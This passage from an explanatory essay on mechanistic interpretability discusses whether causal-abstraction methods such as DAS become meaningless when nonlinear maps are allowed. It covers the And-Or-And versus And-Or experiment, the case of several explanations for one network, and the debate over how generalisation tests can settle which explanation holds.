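These assumptions are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer with random weights satisfies the second with probability 1, if one ignores rounding. The third can fail in theory, because some language models may be unable to produce certain tokens, but earlier work suggests this is rare.

The proof builds φ one layer at a time. Only countably many hidden states can occur at a layer, while there are uncountably many real numbers, so φ can give each hidden state a code in which each coordinate alone identifies that state. The hidden state determines the value of every variable in the algorithm, so the researcher can assign a coordinate to each variable and use it to look up the variable's value.

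A swap usually creates a combination of coordinates that no ordinary run produces, which leaves open where φ⁻¹ sends it. The coordinates determine the algorithm's output. By the third assumption, and because networks are continuous, uncountably many hidden states produce that output, so φ⁻¹ can send the combination to one that is not yet in use.

Without a swap, φ⁻¹ undoes φ and the network runs normally, so it has to solve the task. After a swap, the map computes the answer and the network only outputs it. This includes the joint swaps that measure an interaction, so the measured interaction will be whatever the algorithm specifies.

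The theorem shows only that such a map exists. Sutter and colleagues call it an extreme form of overfitting and say the theorem guarantees nothing about learning the map from limited data.

### What the maps could learn

In practice, Sutter and colleagues could often learn such a map. They compared choosing the best neurons without a map, using a linear map as in DAS, and using a reversible neural network that can represent complicated nonlinear functions.

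The first test used a small network trained on hierarchical equality. As in the original DAS experiments, linear maps found the two equality relations in the early layers, but IIA fell substantially by the third layer. With nonlinear maps, IIA was close to perfect at every layer. A researcher using linear maps would conclude that the network has combined the two relations by the third layer, while one using nonlinear maps would conclude that they are still separate.

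They then repeated the test on a network with random weights. The most complex map reached an IIA of over 80% on new data, where guessing would score about 50%. Simpler maps reached high scores only gradually as the network was trained.

A random network violates the fifth assumption, so the theorem does not apply to it. The score can still be high because the map rewrites the hidden state in each swap. An IIA well above the network's ordinary accuracy is therefore a warning sign that the map may be doing the computing.

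The language-model experiments used the indirect object task and four Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The algorithm had one variable for the order of the names, which determines whether the answer is the first or the second name. Only the two larger models learned the task, but nonlinear maps aligned all four with the algorithm, and the alignment was perfect when the weights were random. The alignment was weaker for the two smaller models after full training, perhaps because their hidden states had become too similar for the map to separate.

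The largest model began to learn the task around training step 3,000. An eight-layer map had near-perfect IIA at every stage, including before training. Linear maps had near-perfect IIA only in the fully trained model, and their scores roughly followed the model's performance.

The flexible map for the random model had apparently memorised facts about particular names. The training and test sentences had been different, but they drew on the same names. When Sutter and colleagues used separate sets of names for training and testing, they could no longer align the random model. The trained model still had perfect IIA with a nonlinear map and fairly high IIA with a linear one.

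Flexible maps don't always succeed. One algorithm for the equality task copies the first object to an internal variable and does the rest in one step. Its IIA stayed near 50% with all three kinds of map, although the theorem suggests that a suitable map exists. The nonlinear map reached over 99% on its training data with 1,000 examples, but could not get above 55% with 1.28 million. The network had kept the necessary information, since no two of 1.28 million inputs gave the same hidden state. But inputs with the same two equality relations could have extremely similar hidden states, which probably made the first object's identity hard to extract.

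### An AND that passes for an OR

The experiment that bears most directly on interactions uses two algorithms with the same behaviour. Let a, b and c each say whether a pair of objects matches. By the distributive law,

$$(a\land b)\lor(b\land c)\;=\;b\land(a\lor c).$$

The algorithm on the left, which Sutter and colleagues call And-Or-And, computes "a and b" and "b and c", then combines them with OR, which has an interaction of −1. The And-Or algorithm on the right computes b and "a or c", then combines them with AND, which has an interaction of +1. The two algorithms give the same output on every input.

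Sutter and colleagues trained two networks, each to use a different algorithm, on interchange interventions as well as ordinary inputs. They then tested each network for both algorithms at the layer where they had placed the variables.

| Network trained to use | Map | IIA for And-Or-And | IIA for And-Or |
|---|---|---|---|
| And-Or-And | None or linear | About 100% | About 75% |
| And-Or-And | Nonlinear | Near 100% | Near 100% |
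| And-Or | None or linear | About 65% | About 100% |
| And-Or | Nonlinear | About 100% | About 100% |

Linear maps identified the right algorithm each time. With nonlinear maps, a researcher could find nearly perfect evidence for either sign of the final interaction.

This is good evidence for linear maps, but training had put the variables in separate groups of neurons, where a linear map can isolate them. If a network had encoded the variables nonlinearly, a test using linear maps might reject the right algorithm.

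Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma. Researchers who allow only linear maps assume that networks store information linearly, but if they allow any map, almost everything passes the test. There is no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow in between. They compare the dilemma to an older debate about probes, which can memorise a relation that the network doesn't use if they are complex enough. That debate produced several ways to limit or measure a probe's complexity but no agreed solution.

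### When two inputs always agree

Even a very simple map can mislead if the inputs don't vary enough. Suppose a network has two inputs, X₁ and X₂, that are always equal in the available data. X₃ copies X₁, and the output X₅ copies X₃. X₂ affects only X₄, which nothing else uses, so the output depends only on X₁.

The proposed summary is a chain in which Y₂ copies Y₁ and Y₃ copies Y₂. The map reads Y₁ from X₂, Y₂ from X₃ and Y₃ from X₅, so the summary names the wrong input as the cause. It still passes every available test:

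| Inputs (X₁, X₂) | Intervention | Network, after the map | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | None | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |
| (0, 0) | Set X₃ and Y₂ to 1 | (0, 1, 1) | (0, 1, 1) |
| (1, 1) | None | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) |
| (1, 1) | Set X₃ and Y₂ to 0 | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
| (1, 0), a new input | None | (0, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 0) |

This summary would fail Beckers and Halpern's strict definitions if a researcher could set X₁ alone, because that changes the output. A test that uses only the available inputs wouldn't reveal this, because those inputs always give X₁ and X₂ the same value. For the same reason, it couldn't distinguish an AND of the two from an OR.

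As long as the inputs stay equal, the summary's predictions are all correct, but it is still wrong about the mechanism. This matters because interpretability is meant to explain how a network reaches its outputs, so that people can predict what it will do elsewhere. Adding the condition "only when X₁ equals X₂" would prevent the false prediction for (1, 0), but the summary would still give the wrong cause.

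No test on a finite set of inputs can guarantee that a summary will generalise unless the researcher assumes something about the inputs or the network. For any summary, someone could construct a network that fits it on the tested inputs and departs from it on the next one. But this limit doesn't account for the problem with this summary, which gets the mechanism wrong even on the tested inputs.

### Several explanations for one network

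These examples are deliberately awkward, but ordinary trained networks also have conflicting explanations. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks on simple logical functions, using networks small enough for them to check every candidate explanation. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true.

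They followed both of the usual strategies. Starting from the network, they found many circuits that each computed XOR perfectly on its own, and several valid interpretations of the neurons in a given circuit. Starting from algorithms, they tested only two candidates, and each had an IIA of 100% in several different places.

Such differences can matter for interactions. For instance, XOR can be written as "at least one" AND "not both", or as "only the first" OR "only the second". The final step has an interaction of +1 in the first formula and −1 in the second. Each formula also has one joint state of its two parts that no input produces (in the second formula, both parts can't be true at once), and the interaction depends on the final step's output in that state.

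Philosophers of science often accept several explanations of the same thing when the explanations serve different purposes or simplify in different ways. Méloux and colleagues held both the purpose and the method of simplification fixed, and the explanations still conflicted. They suggest that researchers could still be pragmatic and accept any explanation that allows prediction and control. Those who want a unique explanation would need stricter criteria, or several kinds of evidence at once.

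Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, avoid choosing among the explanations by asking whether two networks share an interpretation, without specifying what it is. They define two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

The method makes variants of each network by changing components outside its circuit, on the assumption that this leaves the interpretation unchanged. It then checks whether a network's hidden states are more similar to those of its own variant than to those of the other network. The congruity score is 0 if they are always more similar to the variant's, and 1 if they are equally likely to be more similar to either.

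Sun and Toneva first tried this on six hand-written algorithms for checking whether a list is a permutation of the numbers 1 to 10, with 100 networks for each. Networks with the same algorithm scored high against each other. The average score was 0.43 between networks with different sorting algorithms and 0.01 between networks that sort and networks that count. On the indirect object task, the average score was 0.13 between GPT-2 and Pythia models, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families. Earlier circuit studies had also found that the families solve the task differently.

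This is a promising way to extend a careful study of a small model to a larger one, but it can't show which of several explanations is right. It also measures similarity with linear maps, so the dilemma still applies. The heads outside GPT-2's indirect object circuit interact strongly with the circuit, so changing those heads to make variants may also change the mechanism.

### The defence: true, but not always explanatory

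Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem and still defend causal abstraction. They define implementation relative to a class of permitted maps. A network implements an algorithm if a map from that class turns the network into an equivalent causal model and the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of that model. The class might be limited to rotations or include every one-to-one function.

Geiger and colleagues see the theorem as the latest in a line of "triviality arguments". The philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that, on a loose enough definition, almost any physical object implements almost any program. Geiger and colleagues accept that, with no limit on the maps, a network does implement all these algorithms. With the map, a researcher knows exactly how to control the network in the algorithm's terms, including how to change one variable and leave the others alone. If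 the aim is to explain a fixed set of inputs and outputs for one network at one time, they doubt that anyone could ask for more.

But people who see a small sample of a network's behaviour nearly always want to know what it will do on other inputs, or after further training. A good explanation should predict new cases, so Geiger and colleagues separate the claim that a network implements an algorithm from the claim that the algorithm explains the network.

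Suppose a child can do the equality task with shapes and faces. If the child has learned to compare two relations, we would expect them to succeed with arrows pointing up or down too. If they fail, the algorithm described a narrower skill. Geiger and colleagues cite similar evidence from language models. Huang and colleagues (2025) used linear maps to locate causal variables, and those variables helped predict how a model would do on altered versions of a task, such as prices in an unfamiliar currency.

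They think this may partly justify linear maps, because a later layer can easily read information stored linearly. They also say that nobody has yet found a causal variable with a nonlinear representation in a pretrained large language model. Their nonlinear examples come from small networks or from a model trained on the board game Othello, and a later study disputed the Othello finding. They still expect researchers to face more complicated representations, and they expect the right class of maps to vary with the system and the task.

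### What generalisation can settle

Despite their different conclusions, both sides say that generalisation should be central. Sutter and colleagues' experiment with separate names supports this, since it distinguished the trained model from the random one.

Sutter and colleagues cite strong evidence that some concepts have nonlinear representations, including a study of language models that arrange the days of the week in a circle. Geiger and colleagues cite the same study as an example of linear features with more than one dimension. This case is no obstacle to DAS, because a rotation can isolate the plane that contains the circle. But the two readings show that "linear" needs a definition before anyone can say whether the evidence supports the claim that representations are linear.

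Geiger and colleagues also overstate how hard the flexible maps are to find. They say even multi-layered reversible networks couldn't learn them. That was true for the algorithm that copies the first object, but the same kind of map reached near-perfect IIA for several other algorithms.

Testing on new data does not always expose a map that does the computing. The random equality network scored over 80% on objects that were not in the map's training data, presumably because the map had learned something general about equality. A safer test is to use the algorithm to predict what the network does on new inputs without any swap. The map plays no part in this test, so a random network would fail it.

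However, that test can't settle every claim about interactions. And-Or-And and And-Or give the same answer on every input, so testing ordinary behaviour on new inputs can't distinguish them. Only an intervention can show whether the network's last step is an OR or an AND, and the result depends on which maps the researcher allows.
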